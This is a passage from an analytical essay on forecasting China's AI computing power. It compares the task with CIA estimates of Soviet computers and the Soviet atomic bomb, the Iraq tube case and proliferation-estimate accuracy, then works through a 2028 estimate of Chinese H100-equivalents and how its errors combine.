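| Supercomputers | At least 9 years | First American delivery in 1976, no Soviet one expected before 1985 |

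A first delivery shows little more than that a working machine existed, so the last column is an attempt to adjust for quantity. That adjustment can be large. The CIA dated the first delivery of the ES-1065, the fastest Ryad of its generation, to 1982. By Przhijalkovskiy's count, Soviet factories had made two by the end of 1985 and made three more after that. A chart of first deliveries gives those five machines the same weight as the 3,828 ES-1022s.

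The CIA expected the American lead to grow by one to three years in all the main technologies by 1986, and to keep growing through the decade. It was right that the lead would grow. Przhijalkovskiy, who was well placed to know, wrote that the gap between the Ryads and IBM's machines kept widening because the Soviet electronics industry could not supply large integrated circuits. Because of this shortage, half of the third generation of Ryads never appeared.

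The 1980 forecast is easier to test because it was more specific. The CIA predicted that in the late 1980s the Soviet bloc would use computers comparable to Western models of the early 1970s. The most common Ryad built between 1986 and 1990, the ES-1036, ran about 400,000 operations a second, roughly the speed of IBM's mid-range machines of the early 1970s. But the factories also built 408 of the ES-1066, which was nearly 14 times as fast, so the CIA underestimated the best machines even though it was right about the typical one. Forecasts of a rival's average equipment are often poor guides to what its most important users have.

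In 1985 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union had enough computers for high-priority projects that needed only a few, and that everyone else, including Soviet allies, would have to wait. It thought computers rarely held up a particular weapon. Soviet intercontinental missiles carried three computers each, because one was not reliable enough, and no test flight had failed because of the computers. The Soviet lag in computing hurt projects that needed a huge amount of calculation, such as missile defence, and slowed the modernisation of ordinary industry. Four decades later, Heim made much the same argument about China's shortage of chips.

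### Why the lag grew

Most of the causes the CIA listed for this lay in the Soviet economy rather than the embargo. Factories pursued quotas at the expense of quality. Secrecy kept engineers from learning what other institutes had already done. Managers gained little by taking risks, and designers often handed over plans that the factories could not build. Customers got hardly any help, and another CIA memorandum described computers standing unused for months because nobody was there to program them. Working machines ran 11 to 12 hours a day, while Western companies considered 16 to 18 economic.

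One purchase helps separate the effect of the embargo from that of weak Soviet industry. In the 1970s the Soviet Union bought a complete factory from Japan to make plated-wire memory, an older type that withstands radiation. The Japanese handed it over in December 1976, with documents detailed enough for the Soviets to build more like it. Its nominal capacity was 120 million bits a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than eight million, or about 4% of capacity. The CIA's sources blamed the poor quality of Soviet metals. The Soviet Union had got around the embargo, but the factory still depended on materials from its own weak industry. The Japanese supplier stopped making that type of memory the year the factory opened.

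China's chip industry, unlike the Soviet one, sells to demanding customers, who can buy elsewhere, and has a large civilian economy to learn from. The Soviet lag is therefore probably a poor guide to how fast China's will grow. But the gap between a factory's rated capacity and its output has little to do with central planning, and outsiders still have to guess at it for SMIC and CXMT.

The last Ryads show that a successful design may never reach production. Amdahl had used large custom circuits called gate arrays since 1976, and other American and Japanese companies were using them by 1984. Soviet engineers put some into a computer, the ES-1087, in 1988. A government commission tested it and recommended full production, but the plant in Penza that was supposed to build it refused because it lacked the money and spare equipment. Anyone who learned only of the test would have recorded a Soviet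 advance about twelve years after Amdahl's, even though customers never got the machine.

Soviet plans for personal computers also fell short. In January 1986 the government ordered three ministries to start making about a million IBM-compatible machines as soon as possible. The main producer, in Minsk, had made about 116,000 by the time it stopped in 1997.

### A total for the whole country

In 1986 the CIA tried to estimate the Soviet Union's total computing power, which is closer to what ChinaTalk and Epoch AI do now. A memorandum put it at about 10% of the American level for general work but only about 1% for scientific work. The range around each figure was about tenfold, far wider than the range on Zakaria's total for China, although his range partly reflects how he chose to model the unknowns.

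There is no simple check on the 10%, because American general-purpose computing was spread over a great many makers and models. The 1% is easier to test roughly from other numbers:

1. Scientific work in the Soviet Union relied heavily on the BESM-6, an excellent design from the 1960s. Factories made 454 of them. Soviet designers rated it at about half a million operations a second by the Western method, which makes about 230 million in all.
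2. The newer El'brus-1 was supposed to have up to ten processors. The CIA estimated that five to ten computers had been built each year since 1979, and nearly all those known to one source had a single processor. Sixty of them at 1.5 million operations a second would add 90 million.
3. Cray, the leading American maker of supercomputers, delivered an average of seven a year between 1976 and 1984, or about 60. Its first model, the Cray-1, could do 160 million operations a second at its peak, so 60 would do about 9.6 billion.

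On these figures, the two main Soviet scientific computers had about 3% of the combined speed of Cray's machines. Peak speed overstates the Cray's advantage, and some Crays went to other countries, but the comparison also leaves out every other American scientific computer. The CIA's estimate of 1% looks reasonable, and the true figure was very likely within the CIA's range.

The difference between 10% and 1% matters more than the precision of either figure. A country can be ten times further behind in one kind of work than in another, so a single national ratio would have hidden the weakness that most concerned Soviet scientists. Similarly, an Ascend chip can do half an Nvidia chip's work in serving models and a fifth of it in training them.

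The Soviet Union was slow to develop supercomputers. *The Institute of Precision Mechanics and Computer Technology*, a 1998 history of the organisation behind the El'brus machines, describes the long and problematic development of the first two models. By 1987 the delays had led the Ryad designers to plan their own supercomputer. In November 1990 the Los Angeles Times article *Gains Reported in Soviet Supercomputer Power* reported that the El'brus-3-1 was nearly complete. Peter Wolcott, an American computer scientist just back from the Soviet Union, had heard there that it would reach about 560 million operations a second, as much as some mid-range American and Japanese supercomputers. This was perhaps the closest the country had come to parity, but the Soviet government, which was funding the machine, collapsed a year later.

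### Two Chinese supercomputers

The best-known embargo that seemed to backfire was on processors for Chinese supercomputers. The TOP500 list ranks the world's fastest machines twice a year by Linpack, a test of how fast they solve a very large set of equations using 64-bit numbers. In early 2015 the leader was Tianhe-2 in Guangzhou, which used Intel processors and scored 33 petaflops. (A petaflop is a thousandth of an exaflop.) Its owners planned to double its peak speed to 110 petaflops that year with more Intel parts, according to TOP500's *Uncle Sam Shocks Intel With a Ban on Xeon Supercomputers in China*. In April the United States barred Intel from selling high-end processors to several Chinese supercomputing centres.

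In June 2016 a new Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place in the TOP500 supercomputer ranking with 93 petaflops, almost three times Tianhe-2's score. It ran entirely on Chinese processors. Each had a peak speed of just over three trillion operations a second, about the same as the Intel chip that Washington had just banned. Many people concluded that the ban had pushed China into making its own chips.

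The ban probably made no difference to TaihuLight's timing because, as Feldman (2016) pointed out in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, the machine was already due to receive the new chips when the ban came. The same organisation had built a supercomputer in 2011 with an older processor from the same family, and it spent the next five years developing a processor about 20 times as fast. Feldman did think the ban had led to a more concerted national effort on such chips.

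The ban did have an immediate effect, which drew much less attention. Feldman wrote that the Tianhe-2 upgrade would probably have taken China to around 100 petaflops well before TaihuLight arrived. China therefore lost some months of progress at the top end and one very large machine. The 2016 list does not show that loss because it includes only computers that were built.

TaihuLight was an unusual working sample because a single order used 40,960 processors. It was also useful for science, and two programs that sustained 30 to 40 petaflops on it were finalists for supercomputing's main prize. But its designers had economized on memory, giving it 1.3 petabytes, slightly less than Japan's K computer, which was about a ninth as fast. Jack Dongarra, who helps compile the list, had reservations about parts of the design but still concluded that it was "not just a stunt machine". Nobody disclosed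 the chip's manufacturing process, so outsiders could not judge how many more a Chinese factory could make.

After that, the evidence became much thinner because China stopped submitting its largest systems to the TOP500. Jon Peddie Research's *China's LineShine tops the TOP500* (2026) dates China's last Linpack result to 2019, and the Express Tribune reported a gap of three years since the last Chinese listing of any kind. A forecaster relying on the TOP500 would have seen no progress in Chinese supercomputing while the United States passed an exaflop.

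In June 2026 LineShine, a new machine at the national supercomputing centre in Shenzhen, entered the TOP500 list in first place. It scored 2.198 exaflops, about 22% more than the American El Capitan, using Chinese processors, networking and operating system. *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026) reports that a team led by Lu Yutong of Sun Yat-sen University designed it. Before the list came out, Jon Peddie Research had cautioned that no verified benchmark supported the target of two exaflops. That was sensible at the time, but the machine beat the target by 10%.

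LineShine is also unusual because it has no GPUs, the processors that do most AI work. It uses only general-purpose processors (CPUs), with 304 cores each. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives results for three benchmarks, and LineShine's lead depends on the benchmark.

| Benchmark | What it tests | LineShine | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linpack | Equations in 64-bit numbers | 2.198 exaflops (1st) | 1.809 exaflops (2nd) |
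| HPCG | Calculations limited by moving data | 22.0 petaflops (1st) | 17.4 petaflops (2nd) |
| HPL-MxP | Equations solved mostly in shorter numbers | 7.92 exaflops (4th) | 16.7 exaflops (1st) |

Of the three tests, HPL-MxP is the closest to AI work because, like AI models, it uses low-precision numbers. Most computers run much faster on it than on Linpack. El Capitan ran 9.2 times as fast, but LineShine ran only 3.6 times as fast because its processors lack the special units for low-precision numbers that AI chips have. LineShine is the world's fastest supercomputer on Linpack, but on HPL-MxP it has less than half the speed of El Capitan, which is second on Linpack.

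Measured in 16-bit arithmetic, LineShine's 7.92 exaflops corresponds to roughly 8,000 H100e, the unit used earlier for data centres. Its theoretical peak would give perhaps 11,000, if its speed doubles each time the numbers halve in length. Huawei's Horinger campus has about 81,000 H100e, so LineShine, the top machine on the TOP500 list, would add only about a seventh to it, even at the higher estimate. The experts quoted by The Express Tribune were right to read the result as evidence of China's wish for self-sufficiency more than of its standing in AI.

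LineShine is still evidence about manufacturing. Its 13.8 million cores, at 304 per processor, amount to about 45,000 processors, each with more than 15 times the peak speed of TaihuLight's. That is more than a laboratory could produce by hand but far fewer than the 1.5 million AI chips that Huawei hopes to make this year. TOP500 reported no other big Chinese system on its November list, but LineShine's sudden appearance suggests that there may be others China has chosen not to submit.

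### SMIC's seven-nanometre phone chip

The US export rules of October 2022 aimed to stop Chinese factories from making logic chips at 14 or 16 nanometres and below. On 29 August 2023, Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro phone. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart, found that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had made the phone's processor on a seven-nanometre process. This alarmed members of Congress, who had understood that the controls would prevent such a chip.

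It should have surprised specialists less, because TechInsights had found a SMIC chip of roughly the same class in a Bitcoin-mining machine a year earlier. TSMC had also shown that seven-nanometre chips could be made without EUV machines, using a process that went into volume production in 2018. But the Bitcoin chip was small and repeated the same simple circuit many times, so it did not show whether SMIC could make such chips cheaply and often enough for a mass-market product.

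As evidence came in, officials changed which of the three outcomes they discussed. In September 2023 Raimondo told a House committee that the United States had no evidence that China could make seven-nanometre chips "at scale". By April 2024, when Huawei had clearly sold many phones, she told CBS's *60 Minutes* that the chip was "years behind" American ones and that this showed the controls were working. Both statements were defensible, but the second was about how the chip compared with American ones, so it did not support her earlier claim about quantity.

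Analysts also underestimated how many chips would be made. Reuters reported in September 2023 that some research firms expected yields below 50% and output of only two to four million chips. In the first quarter of 2024, Huawei shipped 11.7 million phones in China and led the market for the first time in more than three years, according to the research firm Canalys. Some of those phones had other processors, but the forecast was still too low.

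That success was much weaker evidence about AI chips, because their dies are larger. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's phone-chip example, a wafer gives about 310 working phone processors but only enough working dies for seven Ascend 910Cs. SMIC could make ten million phone processors from about 32,000 wafers, less than a month's output at its estimated capacity for the end of 2025. A million 910Cs would need more than 140,000 wafers.

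The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the 910C's yield had risen to about 40%, from about 20% a year before. If defects land at random, the number of defects per square centimetre fell by a little over 40%. The yield of the small phone processor would have risen only from about 72% to 83%, so anyone watching phones would have seen little of the progress. The reported yields warrant some caution, though, because many of the 910Cs made in that period contained dies from TSMC, and a yield for finished chips may combine the two factories' work.

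SMIC did not close the gap with TSMC. Apple began selling phones with TSMC's seven-nanometre chips in September 2018, almost five years before Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, and began selling phones with TSMC's three-nanometre chips within weeks of that launch. At the end of 2025 TechInsights found a newer SMIC process in another Huawei phone. It was the densest yet made in China, but less dense than the five-nanometre process TSMC had supplied for Apple's phones since 2020. Measured by when the first product went on sale, SMIC was about five years behind in 2023 and at least five years behind in 2025. The CIA would have added several years for quantity and quality, as it did for Soviet mainframes, because TSMC makes far more of these wafers and loses far fewer dies on each.

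## Weapons programmes that intelligence misjudged

The CIA judged Soviet computing fairly well, but in its first years it badly misjudged a more important Soviet programme, the atomic bomb. On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that American analysts had not expected until about mid-1953. Like China's chip industry, the Soviet project worked under export restrictions and seemed to lack an essential material. Steury (2005) traced the mistake through the declassified estimates in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*.

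### The uranium ceiling

The Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE), which wrote the CIA's national estimates until 1950, first estimated a date for the Soviet atomic bomb in October 1946. Its analysts described forecasts that far ahead as educated guesswork, but the estimate became firmer over time.

| Date of estimate | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Some time between 1950 and 1953 |
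| December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but "doubtful" before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The last estimate before the first Soviet nuclear test came out five days ahead of it. On 20 September, three weeks after the test and three days before President Truman announced it, ORE repeated mid-1953 as the most probable date (Burr, 2009, *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*). The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, then argued that the agency had been only a "few months" out. That is roughly true of the earliest date it gave, but the most probable date was almost four years out.

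Analysts could see very little of the Soviet atomic project. By March 1948 the CIA's field officers were reporting that no useful scientific information was leaving the country. But the uranium supply seemed measurable. The United States and Britain controlled nearly all the known rich ore, which was at least 50% uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2%. From April 1946, Western governments also restricted exports of equipment that might help produce uranium. In March 1948 analysts assumed that these restrictions were working and concluded that Soviet atomic plants were running close to capacity because they lacked equipment.

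The CIA already had evidence against this. In December 1946 an engineer reported that a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, had started making 500 kilograms of distilled calcium a day. By mid-January the works was shipping 30 tons a month. The United States made only three to five tons a year, partly because it used magnesium for the same job. Calcium that pure can separate uranium metal from its ore, and Steury writes that such a quantity had no plausible non-nuclear use. In July 1947 a source at the works supplied shipping papers for three rail cars of calcium bound for a uranium plant near Moscow. The CIA later tested samples and found them suitable for making uranium.

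The calcium and ore figures clashed badly. Two atoms of calcium free one atom of uranium, so 30 tons of calcium could free at most about 89 tons of uranium. The CIA's calculation of up to 60 tons a month was reasonable after allowing for waste. But in June 1947 its analysts estimated that the Soviet Union had only 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in the ground. At 60 tons a month, the oxide would have run out in about seven months and the uranium in the ground in about three more years. Either the Soviet Union was building an industry that it could not supply for long, or it had much more uranium than the analysts thought.

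Soviet miners were already working deposits in the Urals that Western analysts knew nothing about. Relying on the ore figure, the analysts wrote that a project this large "cannot be supported by the estimated reserves" and that the programme was going badly.

The estimate for Germany was even further off. In July 1949 Gordon Arneson, a State Department official, passed on a forecast that the Soviet Union would exhaust the uranium mines in Saxony in about a year. Mines in Saxony and neighbouring Thuringia stayed open until 1990 and produced more than 200,000 tons of uranium. Estimates of known reserves depend mostly on how hard people have looked, and few people had looked hard for uranium before the war.

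The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) raised earlier estimates of Soviet uranium and of the number of bombs the Soviets would have by 1955. But it kept the probable date of the first bomb at mid-1953, even though scarce uranium had been a main reason for putting the date so late.

In 1949 they found another apparent limit, the Soviet stock of heavy water. A reactor that makes plutonium from natural uranium needs either heavy water or extremely pure graphite to slow its neutrons. The CIA had proof that the Soviet Union was producing heavy water on a large scale. Arneson said that if Soviet scientists used only heavy-water reactors, they could not have enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951. He called the stock of heavy water "the absolutely limiting factor". He did not rule out a graphite reactor, but noted that there were not even low-grade rumours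 of suitable graphite.

The Soviet project's plutonium came from a graphite reactor. Igor Kurchatov, who led the project, told Stalin in 1946 that his team had chosen graphite because it was quicker, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*.

Analysts also used the American bomb project to estimate when the Soviet Union could have a bomb. In June 1947 they believed that the Soviet Union had, at best, a small pilot reactor like the one American scientists had started in December 1942. The Americans tested a bomb 31 months after starting theirs, so the analysts counted 31 months from June 1947 and called the resulting date, January 1950, the "absolute lower limit".

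Steury blames this reliance on American experience, but the American interval between first reactor and first bomb was almost exactly right for the Soviet programme. The first Soviet reactor started up in Moscow in December 1946, and the bomb test followed 32 months later. The analysts' worst case was only five months late, mostly because they thought the Soviet reactor was newer than it was. They made a larger error by adding more than three years for Soviet handicaps and subtracting almost nothing for Soviet advantages. Soviet scientists had the published American account of the project, German specialists, spies inside the American programme and, above all, the knowledge that a bomb would work. As late as 1950, the CIA believed that spying had not helped them.

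Poor organisation also contributed. None of the roughly 80 estimates that ORE wrote between 1946 and 1949 dealt solely with atomic energy. In *Book Review Roundtable*, Jackson explains the historian Vince Houghton's argument that American atomic intelligence had worked well against Nazi Germany because one general controlled it, and that the later effort lacked this central control. Analysts might have given the calcium more weight if the work had been better organised. More spying would have helped less, because the CIA already had the key evidence more than two years before the test.

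### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In 2002 American analysts made the opposite mistake about a country under much tighter sanctions. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors had discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was far larger than American intelligence had believed, and had dismantled it. United Nations sanctions then limited what Iraq could buy. The New York Times reported that at the start of George W. Bush's presidency, American agencies agreed, correctly, that Iraq had not restarted the programme, although none thought that Saddam Hussein had lost interest in it.

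In early 2001 US intelligence agencies learned that Iraq planned to buy 60,000 tubes of very hard aluminium from Hong Kong. Such tubes might serve as rotors in gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium for bombs, or as the bodies of small rockets, which Iraq was known to make. In an October 2002 estimate, most of the agencies treated the tubes as evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but specialists at the State Department and the Energy Department thought the tubes were for rockets.

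The Senate Intelligence Committee later found that the available information had pointed to rockets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the international nuclear inspectors, had reported the same in March 2003, the month the United States invaded. The committee also concluded that the main judgements in the October 2002 estimate were overstated or unsupported, PBS NewsHour reported in *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004).

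The tubes show why a suspicious purchase can be weak evidence. The standard rule for updating a belief is

odds after = odds before × (chance of seeing the evidence if the programme exists ÷ chance of seeing it if it does not)

Iraq needed aluminium tubes for its rockets whether or not it was building centrifuges, so it was about as likely to buy them either way. The purchase should barely have changed the odds that it was building centrifuges.

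The rule also applies when no evidence turns up. Suppose that a Soviet graphite programme had a 5% chance of producing a rumour that reached the West. Silence would then be 95% likely if the programme existed and certain if it did not, so it should have lowered the odds that the programme existed by only a twentieth. In Iraq, the agencies explained missing evidence by Saddam's skill at hiding things. That was a fair suspicion while inspectors were out of the country, but they went back in November 2002. If they had a 70% chance of finding a working centrifuge programme, their failure to find one by March should have cut the odds by more than two-thirds. These percentages are only illustrations, but whatever the exact figures, the lack of evidence should have counted for much more in Iraq by March 2003 than in Stalin's Russia.

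### How often the estimates were wrong

People remember the Soviet and Iraqi cases because of their consequences, so the two cases cannot show how common such errors are. Legislators and journalists also investigate failures but rarely successes. According to Steury, ORE judged correctly that threatening Soviet moves in the late 1940s were unlikely to lead to an attack on the West, but its critics remembered its misjudgment of the Soviet bomb.

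Scoring every estimate would correct this, but it is a huge job. The CIA's *Accuracy of Intel Estimates* describes an abandoned attempt to calculate a batting average for almost 20 years of national estimates, which comprised 1,200 to 1,500 papers and at least 25,000 separate judgements. Friedman and Zeckhauser's *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* argues that such scoring could be done, and notes that American intelligence agencies do not do it systematically.

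Several scholars have compared intelligence estimates of foreign nuclear programmes with outcomes, since it is fairly clear who eventually built a bomb. Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount examined 16 of the 25 countries thought to have attempted to develop nuclear weapons. They compared American estimates with what historians later learned, and looked for the causes of errors in policy, culture and the organisation of the agencies. *Misunderestimation* (2006), the conference version of the study, reported that overestimates were much more common than either underestimates or correct estimates. Koch's *Weapons grade* reported that by 2010 Montgomery counted nine overestimates among the 16, including Libya, Iran and North Korea. Montgomery mostly blamed existing policy, because warnings tended to grow more alarming as relations with a country worsened.

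A count like this depends on when the scholar makes it. Montgomery doubted American claims that North Korea was enriching uranium with centrifuges, but then in November 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a hall with about 2,000 of them. The American agencies may still have exaggerated how far the work had got in 2002, but the case no longer looks like a clear overestimate.

In a chapter of Wenger, Jasper and Dunn Cavelty's *The Politics and Science of Prevision*, Jonas Schneider judged 12 declassified American assessments of the worldwide spread of nuclear weapons, each as a whole. They were written between 1957 and 1991. He used only predictions that could prove false, such as those worded with "will" or "is likely to" rather than "might" or "could". Eight of the 12 assessments strongly overestimated how many countries would seek or acquire the bomb, three slightly underestimated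 it, and one had errors that cancelled out. Schneider's explanation is that analysts who knew little about a government's intentions relied on what its factories could do. In 1964 and 1966, for example, they expected India to build weapons soon because it had the facilities.

Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, scored almost 200 of the analysts' judgements from 1957 to 1966 and found that nearly 80% were correct. Accuracy rose from about half in 1957–58 to 87% in the 1960s. The analysts' confidence also came to match the results more closely, based on figures in the *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”*.

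| Confidence implied by the analysts' words | Share correct, 1957–58 | Share correct, 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 35% of 17 judgements | 76% of 33 judgements |
| 95% | 80% of 5 | 82% of 11 |
| Certain | 43% of 14 | 94% of 31 |

Miller attributes the improvement to analysts learning from early failures. Spy satellites probably do not explain it, because the estimates improved most for American allies such as West Germany and Japan, which the satellites did not monitor.

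Miller found that 89% of the judgements in a 1974 estimate were correct, while Schneider places the estimate in a period of consistent overestimates. Both can be right, because most countries never build a bomb. If analysts assess 30 countries and predict that five will build one, but only two of those five do and no others do, the analysts are right about 27 countries, or 90%. They have still predicted two and a half times as many new nuclear powers as there turn out to be.

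This may also partly explain the most favourable result, which comes from Alex Bollfrass's comparison of American, British and German assessments during the Cold War. He reported in Good Authority that the American and British ones were correct well over 90% of the time. He also found that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s, the reverse of Montgomery and Mount's finding. Bollfrass scored how well agencies tracked existing programmes as well as their forecasts, which explains part of the difference but not all of it. The studies therefore do not show that intelligence agencies generally overestimate or underestimate their rivals.

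The evidence on overconfidence is more consistent. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) draws on more than 60,000 assessments of uncertainty by about 2,000 national security officials. The officials were overconfident, as most people are, but two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. Miller's analysts also improved after seeing some of their "certain" judgements fail. Before that, those judgements had been right less than half the time.

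### The same errors with chips

Most of these counts are poor guides to the accuracy of chip forecasts. Miller and Schneider tested whether analysts could predict a government's decision to build a bomb, whereas chip forecasters already know that Beijing wants its own AI chips. The Soviet case is closer, because analysts knew that Stalin wanted a bomb and had to estimate how fast he could get one.

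More recently, American intelligence misjudged how quickly North Korea could develop missiles. Senior intelligence officials admitted that they had assumed North Korea would need about as long as Cold War powers had to master rocket science, according to WRAL's *U.S. Intelligence Failed to Foresee North Korea’s Nuclear Strides*. They had underestimated its access to computer modelling and foreign experts.

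Using the leader's history as a timetable could again make forecasts too slow for Chinese AI models, because a follower can use published methods and knows what is achievable. For chip factories, it would probably have made forecasts too fast. TSMC took two years to get from seven-nanometre phone chips to five-nanometre ones, and a forecaster who expected SMIC to do the same would have underestimated the time it needed. SMIC cannot yet build or buy an EUV machine, whereas Soviet engineers could build every machine they needed for a bomb.

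The mistake of **treating a bottleneck as a hard limit** applies more directly to AI forecasts. The Soviet Union got past its supposed limits by finding more uranium and by using graphite instead of heavy water. Huawei apparently got round its HBM limit by substitution too, using slower memory in the 950PR. Beijing could also raise that limit by having CXMT set aside more wafers for HBM.

A chip forecaster has more ways to notice that a ceiling is wrong. The calcium figures came from a source inside one factory, whereas Huawei's customers talk to journalists and laboratories can buy an Ascend and take it apart. A teardown shows which factory made the die and which company made the memory, but not how many such chips exist. If Huawei were making far more chips than the memory supply seemed to allow, the price of an Ascend should be falling, but the 950PR's price has reportedly risen. That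 suggests supply is tight, though the price would also rise if demand were growing faster than a large supply.

Missing evidence can mislead forecasters in either direction. LineShine surprised anyone who had taken China's absence from the top of the TOP500 to mean that it had no such machines, but it would be just as wrong to assume that every gap in the record hides a large cluster. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate handles this well because its detection rate is an explicit guess that readers can change. By contrast, the agencies that assessed Iraq never put a number on how much they thought Saddam was hiding.

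Silence is more informative in AI than it was in Soviet physics because developers publish their models. Chinese developers compete for customers and usually release a strong model soon after training it, so a long gap without a strong release is some evidence that they do not have a strong model. That evidence would be much weaker if Beijing told them to keep their best models private.

The comparison with nuclear weapons also fails because no single event will show how many chips China has. The Soviet Union became a nuclear power with one successful test, and within days an American weather plane picked up radioactive traces of the explosion, which settled the question. A chip forecast can be 30% too low for years without anyone outside China being able to prove it, though an error of that size matters much less than missing a bomb.

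Bollfrass's results give some reason for caution about the extra evidence. He found that intelligence agencies were less accurate about larger programmes and about those that relied heavily on imports, even though a supply chain abroad ought to be easier to watch. China's computing is large and depends heavily on imported or rented American chips. Bollfrass also found that estimates were better where international inspectors checked civilian nuclear plants, but nobody inspects Chinese data centres. Licence applications under the November rule on rented computing may give Washington a record of the chips abroad, but only from the companies that apply.

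## Building a forecast from its parts

Outsiders know some sources of China's computing much better than others, so a forecaster should estimate each one separately before adding them up:

usable computing = the sum, over all sources, of chips × conversion rate × utilisation

The conversion rate is the number of H100e per chip. Utilisation here is measured relative to an Nvidia chip doing the same job, so an Nvidia chip in a well-run data centre has a utilisation of 1.

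### A worked example for 2028

The table estimates the computing power that Chinese developers could use at the end of 2028. The central values build on estimates by Epoch AI, ChinaTalk and others, but the ranges are illustrative judgements, and no organisation has published this calculation. A range of "×/÷ 1.6" means the true value should lie between the central value divided by 1.6 and the central value multiplied by 1.6, nine times in ten.

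| Source | Chips | H100e per chip | Relative utilisation | Usable H100e | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made in China | 7 million (×/÷ 1.6) | 0.7 (×/÷ 1.2) | 0.8 (×/÷ 1.5) | 3.9 million | 2.0–7.5 million |
| Bought legally | 2.1 million (×/÷ 1.2) | 0.27 (×/÷ 1.1) | 1.0 (×/÷ 1.2) | 0.6 million | 0.4–0.7 million |
| Smuggled | 1 million (×/÷ 2) | 1.8 (×/÷ 1.3) | 0.8 (×/÷ 1.3) | 1.4 million | 0.7–3.2 million |
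| Rented abroad | 0.6 million (×/÷ 2) | 2.5 (×/÷ 1.2) | 1.0 (×/÷ 1.2) | 1.5 million | 0.7–3.1 million |
| Total | | | | 7.4 million | 5–12 million |

The first row starts from the 0.9 million H100e of Chinese-made chips that ChinaTalk counted in the spring of 2026. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei makes 80% of China's AI computing, so Huawei's 880,000 H100e in 2026 imply 1.1 million for the whole country. The example uses the same figure for 2027, when the foreign memory stockpile will be gone. The 2028 figure adds a guess of 450,000 H100e for Huawei chips with slower memory to Epoch AI's one million from Chinese HBM, then divides the sum by 80% to get 1.8 million. The total is 4.9 million H100e, or seven million chips at an average of 0.7 H100e each.

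The other rows rest on bolder assumptions. They assume that legal purchases stop after the H200s that arrived in 2026. They also assume that smugglers bring in 300,000 H100e a year after 2026, about half the current pace, and that rented computing grows by only 50% in two years because of the November licensing rule.

The utilisation of 0.8 for Chinese chips is a compromise. An Ascend's utilisation is close to 1 when a training run goes well, roughly half that when the developer is inexperienced, and can exceed 1 in serving. Smuggled chips also get 0.8 because companies buy them in small batches that are hard to join into one cluster.

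The four sources total 8.8 million H100e before any allowance for utilisation. The Institute for Progress forecast the same total for 2027, a year earlier, but it made that forecast before the licensing rule and expected almost twice as much rented computing.

### How the errors combine

The number of Chinese-made chips could be wrong by a factor of 1.6 and their utilisation by a factor of 1.5. If the two errors are independent, both are unlikely to be at their worst at once, and the combined range is

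exp(√((ln 1.6)² + (ln 1.5)²)) ≈ 1.9

If the first two factors always move together, their ranges multiply to 2.4. Adding the third factor, the conversion rate, barely changes the combined range if the factors are independent, but raises it to 2.9 if they move together. So a forecaster should spend more effort on working out whether the factors with large ranges are linked than on narrowing the smallest range.

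Links between the parts can widen or narrow the forecast's range. If Huawei ships more chips, more developers learn to use them and the software improves, so a high chip count would go with high utilisation, which widens the range. But Huawei made more chips than SemiAnalysis expected in 2026 partly by fitting half of them with slower memory, so those chips do less work on many jobs. A high count then goes with low utilisation, and the two errors partly cancel, which narrows the range.

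The same reasoning applies when adding up the sources. If their errors are independent, a forecaster can square the distance from each central value to the top of its range, add the squares and take the root. This gives about 4.3 million above the central total. The same calculation for the lower ends gives 2.2 million below it, so the range is 5 to 12 million. If every factor in every row were at its worst or best at once, the total would run from 2.7 to 21 million. That range is too wide, because the sources can also replace one another. A company that can no longer rent chips in Malaysia has more reason to buy smuggled ones or Ascends.

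Ranges are much narrower where companies publish accounts. To estimate TSMC's output of three-nanometre wafers, Epoch AI divides reported revenue by an estimated price of $17,000 to $22,000 a wafer. In each quarter of 2025, its result was within 13% of SemiAnalysis's separate estimate. No one can do the same for SMIC's Ascend wafers, because neither SMIC nor Huawei reports that revenue.

### Whether the order could reverse

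American cloud companies own about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold since 2022, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 23 million H100e in 2026 and nearly 100 million in 2028. If output grows by about the same percentage in 2027 and 2028, reaching 48 million in 2027, and American companies get 70% of all three years' output, they will own about 136 million H100e by the end of 2028. That total excludes Google's chips and is 18 times the central estimate for China.

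The United States stays ahead of China even under much less favourable assumptions. If Nvidia's output stayed flat at 23 million a year, American companies would own 64 million H100e, nearly nine times the central estimate for China and three times the extreme one of 21 million. The post on rented computing puts China's share at between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. Using the upper bound in the extreme case, and subtracting those chips from the American total, leaves the United States with 55 million and China with 26 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* judged smuggling unlikely to supply the millions of chips needed to close most of the gap.

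So no plausible combination puts China ahead by 2028, but the ratio could be two to one or well over twenty to one. The ranking of individual companies is less certain than the ranking of countries. A Chinese company with a fifth of the country's 7.4 million H100e would have about 1.5 million, more than the largest data centre in the world holds today.

### Events that would break the sum

The ranges above cover errors that could arise if current conditions largely continue. Four events would change the calculation itself, and a forecaster should report them as separate scenarios because folding them into the central figure hides them. For example, a 15% chance of an extra 3.5 million H100e adds about half a million to the average, but the actual gain would be either 3.5 million or zero. The chances in this table are illustrative guesses too.

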